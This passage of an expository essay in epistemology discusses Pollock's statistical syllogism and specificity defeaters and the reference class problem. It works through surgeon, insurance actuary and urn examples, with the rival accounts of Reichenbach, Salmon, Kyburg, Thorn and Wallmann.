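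The two wordings usually give the same result. According to an abstract in his list of *Publications*, Pollock held that two arguments for a conclusion do not justify it more than either would alone. On that view, the surgeon's belief about Omar is as strong as her better reason, 0.97, under either wording. Someone who thinks that reasons do add up should prefer "different from" to avoid counting some patients twice, since the 291 in the under-fifty group who recovered are also among the 900.

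The wording also makes no difference if the surgeon knows that patients under fifty do better than average but not by how much. The "different from" version would block the inference from the overall rate, but she would also know that the rate for patients under fifty is at least 90%. The statistical syllogism needs only a minimum rate, so she would again have a 0.9 reason.

The wordings do give different results if the surgeon remembers that smokers recover at a different rate from other patients but has forgotten whether it is higher or lower. If Omar smokes, she can't rely on the overall rate under the "different from" wording, but she still can under "lower than". It seems right for her to hesitate, since the overall rate of 90% can be at most ten points too low for smokers but could be much more than ten points too high. So "different from" is slightly better here, though the case must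 be rare.

It is also the right wording when the surgeon wants to know Omar's probability of recovering. A rate of 97% is a reason to doubt that this probability is 0.9, though not a reason to doubt that he will recover. That is why, in the same 2007 paper, Pollock uses "<" in the defeater for the statistical syllogism and "≠" in the defeaters for direct inference.

### How the wording changed

Pollock's 1983 paper includes the statistical syllogism with its projectibility condition, but not the 0.5 threshold or a specificity defeater. It gives a general definition of undercutting defeaters, using the "unless" wording.

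That definition doesn't fit statistical inferences well. Ruth would have the operation whether or not she was going to recover, and anyone who knows this has a reason to deny that she would have it only if she were going to recover. Taken literally, the definition defeats every inference of this kind from the start, just as the "because" wording did for forecasts from a barometer. Replacing "would not be true unless" with "guarantees" doesn't help, because a rate of 90% guarantees nothing about one patient. A separate rule was therefore needed to pick out the facts about Ruth that matter.

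Pollock's 1986 paper has such a rule, and he kept the "lower than" comparison from then on. Other parts of the wording changed:

| Year | Condition on r | Projectibility condition in the syllogism | Projectibility condition in the defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | r must be "suitable" | F with respect to G | No specificity defeater |
| 1986 | None stated | F with respect to G | F with respect to H |
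| 1990 | Above 0.5 | F with respect to G | F with respect to H |
| 1991 | Above 0.5 | None | None |
| 2007 | Above 0.5 | F with respect to G | H must be projectible |

The 1991 paper presents the syllogism as a rough formulation, so the missing conditions probably don't mean that Pollock had changed his mind. The change in the last column is more interesting, because the question in 1986 and 1990 was whether one can generalize about recovery from patients with heart failure, while in 2007 it was whether having heart failure is itself a suitable property. In Pollock's shorter version of *Probable Probabilities*, H must be projectible with respect to G. Both versions of the paper rely on the theory behind OSCAR, the reasoning program Pollock had described in a 1995 book, for how defeaters interact.

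The 1990 book also changes the conclusion of the syllogism to a conditional. In *Recapitulation*, a chapter that summarizes the theory, a high value of prob(F/G) is a reason to believe "if c is a G, then c is an F". The surgeon can add the premise that Ruth has had the operation and conclude, as before, that Ruth will recover. But if someone hasn't recovered, the conditional also lets her conclude that he didn't have the operation.

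Reasoning backward can easily go wrong. Suppose the hospital also admitted 1,000 people for observation only, and two of them are still ill, compared with 100 of those who had the operation. The surgeon meets someone from one of these groups who is still ill. The conditional gives her a 0.9 reason to think he did not have the operation, but 100 of the 102 people who are still ill did have it. If she knows this, the syllogism gives her a 0.98 reason to think he had the operation, which rebuts the first reason. She cannot correct her mistake if she knows only the recovery rate for the operation.

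### What the reasoner must know

In 1986, Pollock described his defeater as "a kind of 'total evidence requirement'". It requires people to reason from the most comprehensive facts for which they know the probabilities. A surgeon who hasn't read Ruth's chart has no defeater, and neither does one who has read it but has no reason to think that heart failure affects recovery. Because the rule only stops them from neglecting information they have, both may reasonably expect Ruth to recover, even though the prediction is a poor one.

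If the first surgeon should have read the chart, she was careless, but her inference was not at fault. The rule covers what she may conclude from what she knows, not when she should find out more.

A surgeon with no statistics on heart failure patients for this operation will often still have a defeater. If heart failure makes most operations riskier, that is a good reason to think it makes this one riskier. The second half of the defeater is then itself a defeasible conclusion. Unless further information defeats it, the surgeon can't rely on the overall rate, and she has no other rate to use instead.

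Suppose the surgeon knows that Ruth has heart failure, that 900 of the 1,000 patients recovered, and that 860 of the 900 without heart failure did. She could subtract to find that only 40 of the 100 patients with heart failure recovered, but this hasn't occurred to her. Pollock's 1983 paper distinguishes two senses of "justified". She is justified in the ordinary sense as long as this reasoning isn't obvious to her, but she isn't "objectively justified", because more reasoning from what she is already justified in believing would defeat her belief.

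It can also be unclear whether someone knows that an individual belongs to the narrower class, as in the preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced. A careful author has good reason to believe each claim in his book, but nearly every book of that length contains at least one false claim. It seems to follow that his does too. He can't tell which claim is false, so it may seem that he shouldn't believe any of them.

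Pollock's solution uses a specificity defeater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that at least one is false is about 0.95. Given that 299 particular claims are true, that probability is only 0.01. So if the author knows that those 299 claims are true, he has a defeater for the inference that his book contains a mistake. Pollock doesn't need to assume that the claims are independent, only that the truth of some doesn't count against the truth of others.

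Pollock sees the difficulty, which is that the paradox calls those 299 claims into question. He replies that undercutters take precedence over rebutters, and gives an example. A room sometimes fills with green poison gas. A warning light on the far wall is green when there is no gas and white when there is, but the white light also looks green through the gas. Engineers who notice this fault put a television camera right in front of the light. One day the light looks green through the window but white on the screen. An observer should conclude that the light is white and the room is full of gas. If the two appearances merely rebutted each other, she should instead suspend judgment. If the light is white, there is gas in the room, which explains why the light looks green through the window, whereas its looking green doesn't explain why it looks white on the screen.

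Pollock concludes that the author may believe that every claim in his book is true. That is hard to accept when the probability that they are all true is about 0.05. In the warning-light case, the camera gives the observer evidence that doesn't depend on the view through the window, and the surgeon learns about Ruth's heart failure from a chart, not from an opinion about whether she will recover. The author has no such independent evidence. He can put his book in the class of books with 299 true claims only by relying on the claims whose joint truth is in doubt. A better rule would require us to establish membership in the narrower class without first settling the disputed question.

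### One basic defeater

In 1991 Pollock called specificity defeaters the "simplest" undercutting defeaters for the statistical syllogism, which suggests there are others. His 1990 book had added "domination defeaters," and the 2007 paper illustrates why they seemed necessary. In its example, 98% of people with enzyme E in their blood have a disease called Roderick's syndrome. Hair color makes no difference, so the figure is also 98% for redheads with the enzyme, but it is only 32% for people with the enzyme who are undergoing radiation therapy.

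Suppose a red-haired patient has the enzyme and is undergoing radiation therapy. The therapy blocks the inference from the enzyme alone, because 32% is lower than 98%. But his doctor could also start from the fact that 98% of redheads with the enzyme have the disease. To block this inference with a specificity defeater, she would need to know that the disease is less common among those redheads who are undergoing radiation therapy, and probably nobody has collected that statistic. The patient's red hair would then make it reasonable to ignore his therapy, which is absurd.

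By 2007 Pollock thought the specificity defeater is the only basic defeater the syllogism needs and that the others follow from it. Most of the paper is about how to form defeasible expectations about unknown probabilities. One of its rules for combining statistics gives 32% for redheads with the enzyme who are undergoing radiation therapy, because red hair makes no difference among people with the enzyme. This is lower than 98%, so the doctor has an ordinary specificity defeater for the inference from red hair and the enzyme.

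The claim is about defeaters specific to the statistical syllogism. Rebutters still apply to the syllogism, as they do to any defeasible reason. If a colleague reports that Ruth died during the operation, the surgeon can give up her prediction without statistics about narrower classes.

The claim also depends heavily on the rules for estimating missing statistics. Suppose that Ruth is 45 and has heart failure but no new valve. The surgeon has no recovery rate for patients with heart failure and no new valve, and nobody has one for patients under fifty with heart failure. Ruth's age gives the surgeon a 0.97 reason to expect recovery, and her heart failure gives a 0.6 reason to expect the opposite. Without a rate for patients under fifty with heart failure, the specificity defeater blocks neither inference, so the surgeon follows the stronger reason and expects recovery, and the heart failure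 again makes no difference. The rule that gave 32% for the redheads puts that rate at about 71%. This is low enough to block the inference from Ruth's age and high enough to block the one from her heart failure, so the surgeon is left with a 0.71 reason to expect recovery. But that reason depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which no patient records have confirmed.

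## A young driver in Maryland and the choice of reference class

An actuary knows that a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland has a 0.07 probability of having an accident within a year. Dan, who is such a driver, applies for insurance and mentions that his girlfriend's name is Martha. The example is Pollock's, with Dan and the actuary added. Pollock says that we wouldn't expect the girlfriend's name to change the probability. Few people would disagree, but it isn't obvious what justifies that expectation.

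The statistical syllogism gives the actuary a 0.93 reason to believe that Dan won't have an accident, but this doesn't help her much, because she could say something similar about most of her customers. To set his premium, she needs the probability that he will have one, which she gets by direct inference from the rate for drivers like him. If that probability is 0.07 and an average claim costs $10,000, she must charge Dan at least $700 to cover the risk.

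### Reichenbach's rule

Dan belongs to many classes, and their accident rates may differ. Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, finds the main elements of this rule already in John Venn's work of 1866, and reduces it to two principles. In slightly simplified wording, with R and R′ for reference classes and T for the property in question:

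- Direct inference: someone who is justified in believing that c belongs to R, and that the frequency of T in R is u, has a defeasible reason to believe that the probability of c's having T is u.
- Subset defeat: she loses this reason if she is also justified in believing that c belongs to R′, that R′ is a subset of R, and that the frequency of T in R′ is not u.

Suppose that Dan delivers food at night, and that 12% (an invented figure) of the young men in Maryland who do this have an accident within a year. The first principle gives the actuary a reason to put Dan's probability of an accident at 0.07 and another to put it at 0.12. By the second principle, the statistic for the narrower class defeats the reason for 0.07, and nothing defeats the reason for 0.12. So she should charge Dan at least $1,200.

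If neither of two classes includes the other, the second principle doesn't apply. Reichenbach thought one should then form no judgment, but Thorn (2019) looks for a better answer in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*.

Nobody has counted the accidents of drivers whose girlfriends are called Martha, so there is no statistic for that class that could defeat a less specific one, and the actuary may ignore the name. But this doesn't explain why ignoring it is safe. When the actuary applies the accident rate for a class to Dan, she assumes that he is as likely to have an accident as a driver picked at random from that class, even though she knows things about him that aren't true of most drivers in it. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, calls it an open problem to specify exactly when this assumption is reasonable.

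### Presumed irrelevance

Pollock's answer is that if prob(A/B) = r, it is defeasibly reasonable to expect that the missing statistic, prob(A/B&C), is r as well. We presume that narrowing a class makes no difference until we have some reason to think that it does. In the example, A is having an accident, B is being a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, and C is having a girlfriend called Martha. Pollock calls the principle "nonclassical direct inference" because its conclusion is another general probability, not a probability about Dan.

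He supports it by counting. Suppose 700 of 10,000 drivers have an accident. Among all the possible groups of 1,000 of these drivers, some contain no accidents and others contain all 700, but about 95% have an accident rate between 5.5% and 8.5%. With a million drivers and groups of 100,000, about 95% of the groups have rates between 6.85% and 7.15%. As the population grows, the share of groups whose rate falls within any fixed distance of 7% approaches 1. Pollock's general probabilities cover all physically possible cases, and there are infinitely many of these, so he concludes that, with probability 1, the rate in a narrower class is within any chosen distance of 7%.

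We can then apply the statistical syllogism to classes rather than people. Practically all narrower classes of these drivers have an accident rate of about 7%. The drivers with girlfriends called Martha are one such class, so we can defeasibly conclude that their rate is about 7%.

Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, points out that anyone who assumes statistical independence by default is already committed to this principle. The probability that a B is both an A and a C is always

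prob(C/B) × prob(A/B&C).

If C makes no difference to the rate of A among Bs, then prob(A & C/B) = prob(C/B) × prob(A/B), so A and C are independent among Bs. The converse also holds if a positive proportion of Bs are Cs. People who apply probability to practical problems assume independence all the time, often apologetically. Pollock reports that many of them accept this assumption but resist the presumption of irrelevance.

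They may have a point, and if so it counts against both. Almost all of the groups in Pollock's count are haphazard collections of drivers that nobody would describe. People have words for driving at night or driving drunk largely because such things matter, so the classes they ask about are not typical of all possible classes. Pollock admits as much about a related principle, which presumes that an unknown probability is 0.5. He says this presumption is almost always defeated in cases of real interest, because we seldom ask about a probability unless we suspect some connection. He also assumes without argument that his probabilities about probabilities satisfy the projectibility condition. Thorn objects that the results depend on how one chooses to represent the problem. The presumption seems safest for facts like Martha's name, where the actuary can think of no connection with accidents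 and would probably have heard of a strong one.

### Deriving the defeater

Of the 10,000 drivers, suppose that 2,000 deliver food at night and that 240 of these have an accident, which gives the rate of 12%. The actuary wants to know the rate among those night drivers whose girlfriends are called Martha. This class is part of both larger ones, so the presumption of irrelevance gives her a reason to expect 7% and another to expect 12%. Pollock derives the result that 12% wins:

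1. Consider all cases in which a class B has a rate of r and C is a narrower class. With probability 1, the rate in C is as close to r as one likes. By the statistical syllogism, this is a reason to expect a rate of r in C.
2. Now consider only those cases in which there is also a class D, narrower than B but including C, with a rate of s. With probability 1, the rate in C is as close to s as one likes.
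3. If s differs from r, it follows that in these cases the probability of finding a rate close to r in C is 0.
4. The cases in step 3 are a narrower class than the cases in step 1, and the conclusion drawn in step 1 has a lower probability there, 0 instead of 1. This is a specificity defeater for the inference in step 1. Nothing defeats the inference to s.

The first two steps can both be right. Most groups of 500 night drivers have rates near 12%, but such groups make up fewer than one in 10³⁴⁹ of the groups of 500 drawn from all 10,000 drivers, far too few to affect what is true of groups in general.

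The defeater also resolves conflicts that are easy to miss. In an example from Pollock, a town's building code allows only commercial buildings to be gray or to have more than one story. Suppose that half the buildings are commercial and 10% of all buildings are gray, which means that 20% of commercial buildings are gray. If we assume that color and height are independent among all buildings, we should expect 10% of multistory buildings to be gray. But if we assume that they are independent among commercial buildings, we should expect 20%, because every multistory building is commercial. The two assumptions contradict each other, and under Pollock's theory we should make the second and expect 20%.

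The actuary still needs a probability for Dan himself. Pollock considers all the physically possible worlds in which everything she knows is true, and defines Dan's probability of having an accident as the proportion of them in which he has one. He then proves that this equals the general probability of having an accident given that one is Dan and that everything the actuary knows is true. Nobody could collect statistics for this reference class, since Dan is its only member. But it falls within the class of young male drivers in Maryland, so the presumption of irrelevance gives it a rate of 0.07. If she knows about the night deliveries, the defeater applies and the rate is 0.12. Carnap had a similar definition, but he thought that logic alone determines the proportions, whereas Pollock holds that they depend on contingent facts about the world.

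### Explaining what has already happened

Philosophers of science faced the same choice of reference class when they asked how statistics can explain an event. Suppose Dan gets through the year without an accident, and someone explains this by saying that 93% of young male drivers in Maryland do. If she knows that he delivers food at night, she has chosen the wrong class, since only 88% of such drivers who deliver food at night avoid accidents.

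Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity rules out her explanation. Roughly, it allows an explanation to cite the rate in a class only if, as far as anyone knows, the individual doesn't belong to a narrower class with a different rate. Hempel wanted to avoid what he called ambiguity, the kind of conflict that arose in his example of John Jones's streptococcus infection. He first presented the requirement as a rough substitute for the requirement of total evidence. In *Maximal specificity and lawlikeness in probabilistic explanation* (1968), he argues instead that the two are independent and have quite different purposes. They differ, for instance, when someone explains Dan's safe year. She already knows that it was safe, so if she had to use all her evidence, its probability would be 1 and the accident statistics would be irrelevant.

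The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, prefers the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous with respect to accidents if no property divides it into parts with different accident rates, not counting properties that can be identified only by checking who had an accident. Suppose someone collected statistics on drivers with girlfriends called Martha and found an accident rate of exactly 7%. Reichenbach's rule would favor this class because it is narrower, while Salmon's would favor the class of all young male drivers in Maryland, if that class is homogeneous. The actuary gets 0.07 from either class, but an explanation of Dan's safe year that mentions Martha's name wrongly suggests that her name was relevant.

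Although one rule favors narrow classes and Salmon's favors broad ones, they agree about most predictions. Thorn notes that Salmon's rule also requires a narrower class when a class isn't homogeneous. And if the statistics someone has for a homogeneous part of a class differ from those for the whole, she knows that the whole isn't homogeneous.

Salmon's condition is harder to meet than Hempel's because it concerns what is true, not just what people know. Lehman's reply to Salmon, also titled *Statistical Explanation*, objects that in general the condition can't be satisfied. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*, discusses a similar worry, that the only homogeneous classes are trivial ones. If speed, ice, reaction times and other factors fully determine who has an accident, we can keep dividing any class of drivers until, in each part, everyone has an accident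 or nobody does. Classes of radioactive atoms may be an exception, but classes of drivers probably aren't. An actuary would have to settle for a class that is homogeneous as far as she knows, which brings Salmon's rule close to Hempel's.

### Why narrower is better

None of this explains why the actuary should prefer narrower classes. Pollock's derivation won't convince a doubter, because its last step already uses the specificity defeater for the statistical syllogism. Thorn remarks that advocates of this preference since Venn have taken little care to argue for it, probably because it is so plausible.

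One argument is that it makes forecasts more accurate. A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error. If the actuary announces a probability of p for an accident, her error is (1 − p)² if the accident happens and p² if it doesn't. Suppose she announces p for every member of a group whose true accident rate is q. Her average error is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

She can't change the first term, which arises because she can't tell which members will have accidents. The second term is 0 if she announces the group's true rate and positive otherwise.

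Now suppose that 2,000 drivers have an overall rate of 0.07, but half of them have a rate of 0.04 and the other half a rate of 0.10.

| Drivers | Number | Accidents | Average error if she announces 0.07 | Average error if she announces each half's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer half | 1,000 | 40 | 0.0393 | 0.0384 |
| Riskier half | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0909 | 0.0900 |
| All | 2,000 | 140 | 0.0651 | 0.0642 |

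Each half's rate differs from 0.07 by 0.03, so announcing 0.07 adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to her average error. In general, replacing the rate for a class with the true rates of its parts lowers the average error by the variance of those rates. If she divided the drivers by their girlfriends' names and the rates were all the same, the variance would be 0 and her average error would stay the same. The argument assumes that she knows the true rates, so it doesn't justify trusting a rate estimated from a handful of drivers.

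Even a small improvement, like this one from 0.0651 to 0.0642, can be worth a lot of money. If she charges everyone $700, she loses $300 on each driver in the riskier half and makes it back on the safer half. A rival who can tell the halves apart could insure the safer drivers for $500, leaving her with customers who cost her $1,000 each.

Thorn proves a more general result. He supposes that a population is divided into cells by the finest descriptions a forecaster can use, and that she knows the rate in every cell. He compares only policies that give the same probability to people she can't tell apart, which excludes an oracle who announces 1 for each driver who will have an accident and 0 for everyone else. Of these, no policy gets a better total score in any cell than announcing that cell's rate. This holds for squared error and every other proper scoring rule, meaning any measure of accuracy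 by which a person expects to do best by announcing her actual probability. A second theorem extends the result to people whom the forecaster can place only in a broader class, such as two cells combined.

Thorn argues that the result holds even when accuracy matters more for some drivers than for others, perhaps because they have expensive cars, as long as the forecaster can recognize those drivers. Her cells then already separate them from the rest, and the result holds within each cell.

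He uses the same kind of reasoning against treating categories of different sizes as equally probable. Suppose that a group has small, medium and large members in the ratio 1:8:1, and that we know only that c is one of them. The probability that c is large is 0.1, not the 1/3 that someone might infer from there being three categories. Announcing 1/3 for every member gives an average squared error of about 0.144, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1.

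Thorn admits that his results won't persuade anyone who prefers linear scoring, which measures error as the distance between the announced probability and the outcome, 1 or 0. Under linear scoring, the actuary would do best to announce 0 for all 2,000 drivers, even though she knows that 140 of them will have an accident. Her average error would be 0.07, compared with about 0.13 if she announced 0.07. This seems a better reason to reject linear scoring than to reject the preference for narrower classes.

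A more serious limitation is that the results concern totals. In the riskier half, 0.07 was a more accurate forecast than 0.10 for the 900 drivers who have no accident. In the safer half, 0.07 was more accurate than 0.04 for the 40 drivers who have one. Dividing the class therefore made the forecast worse for 940 of the 2,000 drivers. Total accuracy still improves because the gains for the other 1,060 outweigh these losses. Thorn notes that the narrower rate also has the better expected accuracy for a driver picked at random. But Dan wasn't picked at random, so to apply the result to him, the actuary must again assume that he can be treated as if he had been.

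### Conditioning on everything

Many Bayesians would say that the actuary doesn't need a rule for choosing classes, because she should work out the probability that Dan will have an accident given everything she knows about him. If she knows about his night deliveries and the 12% rate, these will affect the result.

Thorn replies that the preference for narrower classes doesn't follow from this. Suppose her evidence is that the rate is 7% in the broad class and 12% in the narrow one, and that Dan belongs to both. Under the requirement of total evidence, she must adopt whatever probability she previously gave to his having an accident, conditional on that evidence. The probability calculus doesn't require that probability to have been 0.12. If it was 0.07 or even 0.5, she has still conditioned on everything she knows.

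A natural extra condition is to treat people alike unless one knows of a relevant difference between them. Suppose the actuary knows that exactly 240 of the 2,000 night drivers will have an accident, and she thinks they are all equally likely to. The 2,000 probabilities must add up to 240, so each is 0.12. She can't also treat all 10,000 drivers alike, because then Dan's probability would be 0.07. She has good reason not to, since she knows that Dan drives at night and most of the 10,000 don't. But she also knows that his girlfriend is called Martha, which isn't true of most night drivers. To go on treating the night drivers alike, she has to judge that this difference is irrelevant. So the Bayesian still faces the problem of choosing a reference class, but now in the form of deciding which differences matter.

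Alan Hájek defends a general version of this point in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). People usually raise the problem against frequentists, who define probabilities as frequencies within classes, but Hájek argues that other interpretations of probability face it too. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, which can be divided up in different ways. Carnap's logical probabilities vary with the evidence one chooses. Propensity theorists say that a probability is the tendency of a certain kind of setup to produce an outcome, and Dan's driving belongs to many kinds. Subjectivists who permit any coherent degrees of belief escape the problem, but they can't tell the actuary what to charge. Subjectivists who want degrees of belief to match frequencies have to choose which class's frequencies to use.

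Hájek separates the metaphysical question of what Dan's probability of an accident really is from the epistemological question of which probability should guide us. He answers the first by treating conditional probabilities as basic, which leaves the second open. An accident has one probability given that the driver is a young man in Maryland and another given that he also delivers food at night, and there need be no further fact about which is Dan's real probability.

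Pollock can accept the answer to the first question. He too treats general probabilities as conditional from the start, and his individual probabilities are relative to what somebody knows. On the second question, Thorn complains that people who think the problem is fatal to direct inference typically only describe it. He thinks Hájek's doubts about direct inference depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. He may be right, but that does not affect Hájek's point about the Bayesians. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) makes a similar point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors avoid the difficulties by interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan answers that this does not address the real problem of deciding which objective considerations should count.

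One practical reply, described in a University of Kent blog post, is the legal scholar Edward Cheng's proposal to choose reference classes with the methods statisticians use to choose between models. The main one, Akaike's Information Criterion, rewards a division for fitting the data better and penalizes it for each extra rate it has to estimate. By this criterion, the actuary should divide the 2,000 drivers in the table into two halves. If she had only 100 drivers, with two accidents in one half and five in the other, the rates would be the same as in the table, but she should keep the drivers together.

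*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once, because statistical methods can efficiently minimize it across all the predictions even though they can't solve it for any one person. The accuracy argument likewise gives the actuary, who insures thousands of drivers, an excellent reason to use the 12% rate for Dan, but it gives Dan a weaker reason to accept that figure as his own, since he may know things about his driving that she doesn't.

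## An urn whose contents are partly known

The ACME Urn Company sells urns filled with colored balls, and 51% of all the balls in its urns are red. A customer who picks a ball from one of these urns, and knows nothing else about it, should assign a probability of 0.51 to the ball being red. But the narrowest class that includes the ball contains only that ball, so its rate of red balls is either 0 or 1. If she always preferred narrower classes, she could conclude only that the probability is 0 or 1. The same would happen with every patient and every driver, and direct inference would never be useful.

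Reichenbach's rule requires reliable statistics, but this doesn't help, because the statistic for the one-member class, "the rate is 0 or 1", is completely reliable. Thorn points out that a solution must explain both why the one-member class doesn't support a rival conclusion about the ball and why it doesn't defeat the inference from the 51%, even though its rate certainly isn't 51%.

### Kyburg's intervals

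Kyburg solves this by stating every rate as an interval. "0 or 1" becomes "somewhere from 0 to 1", which rules nothing out and so can't conflict with 0.51. For less extreme cases, he holds that information about a narrower class defeats an inference from a broader one if and only if the interval for the broader class doesn't lie entirely within the interval for the narrower class.

Thorn illustrates this with university degrees. Suppose that 25% of Californians have a degree, and that all we know about southern Californians is that between 10% and 40% of them do. Because 25% lies within that range, Kyburg lets us say that a particular southern Californian has a degree with probability 0.25. If we knew the rate for southern Californians was between 30% and 40%, we would have to use that range instead.

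Loui's *Computing Reference Classes* explains that Kyburg treats two intervals as agreeing if one contains the other, and as disagreeing otherwise. Suppose a baseball team wins between 40% and 80% of its home games, and between 10% and 60% of its home games with a certain pitcher and a certain batter. Neither interval contains the other, so they disagree, and Kyburg uses only the one for the narrower class. He therefore puts the probability of winning a home game with that pitcher and batter between 0.1 and 0.6, rather than between 0.4 and 0.6, where the two intervals overlap.

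*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes an odd result that Kyburg's condition avoids. Someone might know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. If she must use the narrower class, she can say almost nothing about whether a given magpie chirps. If her upper limit for magpies had been 100%, she would have had no information about their rate and could have used the rate for birds. Learning that at least 1% of magpies don't chirp shouldn't make that much difference. Under his condition, she may use the 70% to 80% range in both cases, because nothing she knows suggests that magpies differ from other birds.

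Pollock and the computer scientist Fahiem Bacchus solve the problem differently. Instead of intervals, Pollock reasons from general probabilities, which can lie between 0 and 1 even for a class with one member. Bacchus reasons from expected frequencies. An expected frequency is the average of the rates that a class might have, weighted by how probable each rate is. For the class that contains only the customer's ball, it is

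0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.51,

the same as the rate for all ACME balls. Both accept that a narrower class defeats an inference from a broader one if and only if the two inferences lead to inconsistent conclusions.

### Forty-nine white balls

The customer now learns that her ball comes from an urn with exactly 100 balls. She still has no reason to think that this urn is unusual, so the probability that her ball is red remains 0.51. Then she looks into the urn under a light that shows which balls are white but doesn't let her tell the other colors apart. She counts 49 white balls, so at most 51 of the 100 can be red.

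Thorn says that Kyburg, Pollock and Bacchus would all still let her conclude that the probability is 0.51. For Kyburg, the rate in the urn is now between 0 and 0.51, an interval that contains 0.51. For Pollock and Bacchus, she can infer from the urn only that the probability is no higher than 0.51, which is consistent with its being exactly 0.51.

Thorn calls this conclusion unreasonable, and the arithmetic supports him. The rate in the urn can't be higher than 0.51 but could be lower, so the average of the possible rates is 0.51 only if she is certain that every nonwhite ball in the urn is red. She has seen only that they aren't white. Suppose that 20% of all ACME balls are white. Then 51 out of every 80 nonwhite balls are red, or about 64%. If the nonwhite balls in her urn are typical, she should expect only about 33 of the 51 to be red, and the probability for her ball is about 0.33. If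 40% of all ACME balls are white, it is about 0.43. It is 0.51 only if 49% of them are white, which would mean that every ACME ball is either white or red.

Thorn adapted the case from Stone's *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* (1987), which discusses a long dispute between Kyburg and Isaac Levi about how to choose reference classes. Levi's theory wouldn't allow even the customer's original inference, because it requires, roughly, that the ball be the outcome of a process with known chances. Thorn considers this requirement far too demanding.

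*A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann 2017) retells Stone's version. A company orders 51% red balls for its urns, but the share ordered by its Taiwan division is known only to be between 1% and 52%. Someone can win a meal by guessing whether a ball from a Taiwanese urn is red or black. Kyburg's condition gives red a probability of 0.51, so the person should guess red. Stone and Wallmann think the person should guess black, and almost all of the possible rates favor black.

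### Comparison with an arbitrary class

Thorn's test for defeat compares the narrower class with an arbitrary class of the same size. Imagine that someone tells the customer about a set called R*, and says only that it is part of the broader class and has exactly as many members as the narrower one. For any range of rates, she can ask how probable it is that the rate in R* falls within it, and then ask the same about the narrower class. If her information justifies the same answers for both, she has no special information about the narrower class and may go on reasoning from the broader one. If any of the answers differ, the narrower class defeats the inference. (Thorn adds a parallel condition about the rest of the broader class.)

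We apply the test because we can't reasonably treat an individual as a random member of the reference class if we know it comes from an exceptional part of the class.

In the customer's case, the narrower class is her urn and R* is an arbitrary set of 100 ACME balls. If the company has sold very many balls, the probability that more than 51 are red is about 0.46 for R* but 0 for her urn, so the urn defeats the inference from the 51%. Before she looked inside, she would have assigned the same probabilities to the urn and R*, so the inference was sound.

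For the class that contains only her ball, R* is a set of one arbitrary ACME ball. Its rate of red balls is either 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 is 0.51. Before she looks into the urn, the same is true of the class that contains only her ball, so this class defeats nothing. This is somewhat circular, because the answer for her ball uses the probability that the inference was supposed to establish. Thorn shows that she can consistently ignore the one-member class, but someone who already doubted the inference would have no new reason to accept it.

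The test also helps with an argument against standard Bayesianism. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, argues that a Bayesian cannot consistently follow Reichenbach's rule. In his example, 17% of 21-year-olds get a cough within a year, but 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Someone who knows these rates, and knows that Cheesewright is 21, should give a probability of 0.17 to his getting a cough. If she learns that he has tuberculosis, she should change it to 0.97. If she learns instead that he doesn't, Williamson thinks the rule again gives 0.17, since she has no statistic for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis. Let s be the probability that she gives to his having tuberculosis before she finds out. The laws of probability require that

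0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s),

which is true only if s = 0. She would have to be certain from the start that he doesn't have tuberculosis.

Williamson adopts a nonstandard form of Bayesianism to avoid the contradiction, but the reasoner can also avoid it by rejecting the second 0.17. If the rate is 97% among those with tuberculosis and 17% overall, it must be below 17% among everyone else. Similarly, she knows that the rate among the balls in the urn can't be above 51% and is probably lower. Kyburg's condition would let her keep the 0.17, but Thorn's test would not, because an arbitrary group of 21-year-olds of the same size could have a rate above 17%.

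### When any information defeats

Thorn's test is very strict. We know that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians have a degree. We know slightly less about an arbitrary group of Californians of the same size, because we can't completely rule out that nobody in it has one. Under the test, this small difference defeats the inference from the 25% rate for all Californians, although 0.25 still seems a sensible probability for a southern Californian having a degree.

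In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn admits he had no answer to this objection when he first proposed the test. He now answers that defeat does little harm if we can estimate the rate in the narrower class and reason from the estimate. He estimates this rate by treating the narrower class as one of the many possible subsets of the broader class.

His example is Bill, a soldier in Company B. The company has 100 soldiers, and 25 of them are noncommissioned officers, or NCOs. Bill belongs to the command unit, which has ten members. Either two or three of these are NCOs, depending on whether the company is artillery or infantry, which we don't know. Thorn considers all the ways of choosing ten soldiers from the company that would include two or three NCOs:

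- With two NCOs, there are C(25, 2) × C(75, 8) ways, or about 5.06 trillion.
- With three NCOs, there are C(25, 3) × C(75, 7) ways, or about 4.57 trillion.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. About 53% of these groups have two NCOs and 47% have three, so the expected frequency is 0.53 × 0.2 + 0.47 × 0.3, or about 0.247. (Thorn gives 0.2485 because of a small error in the percentages.) Bill's probability of being an NCO is therefore close to the company's overall rate of 0.25.

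The method also gives better answers in cases like Stone's. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 has some property, and at most half of a subclass of 100 has it. Thorn calculates an expected frequency of 0.4652 for the subclass, whereas Kyburg's condition gives 0.5. For the customer's urn, the method gives about 0.47 if ACME has sold very many balls.

Wallmann's reply to Thorn is that this method gives unreasonable results. He keeps the lower possible rate in Bill's unit at 20% and raises the higher one:

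| Possible rates in the command unit | Probability of the higher rate | Probability that Bill is an NCO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 30% | 0.474 | 0.247 |
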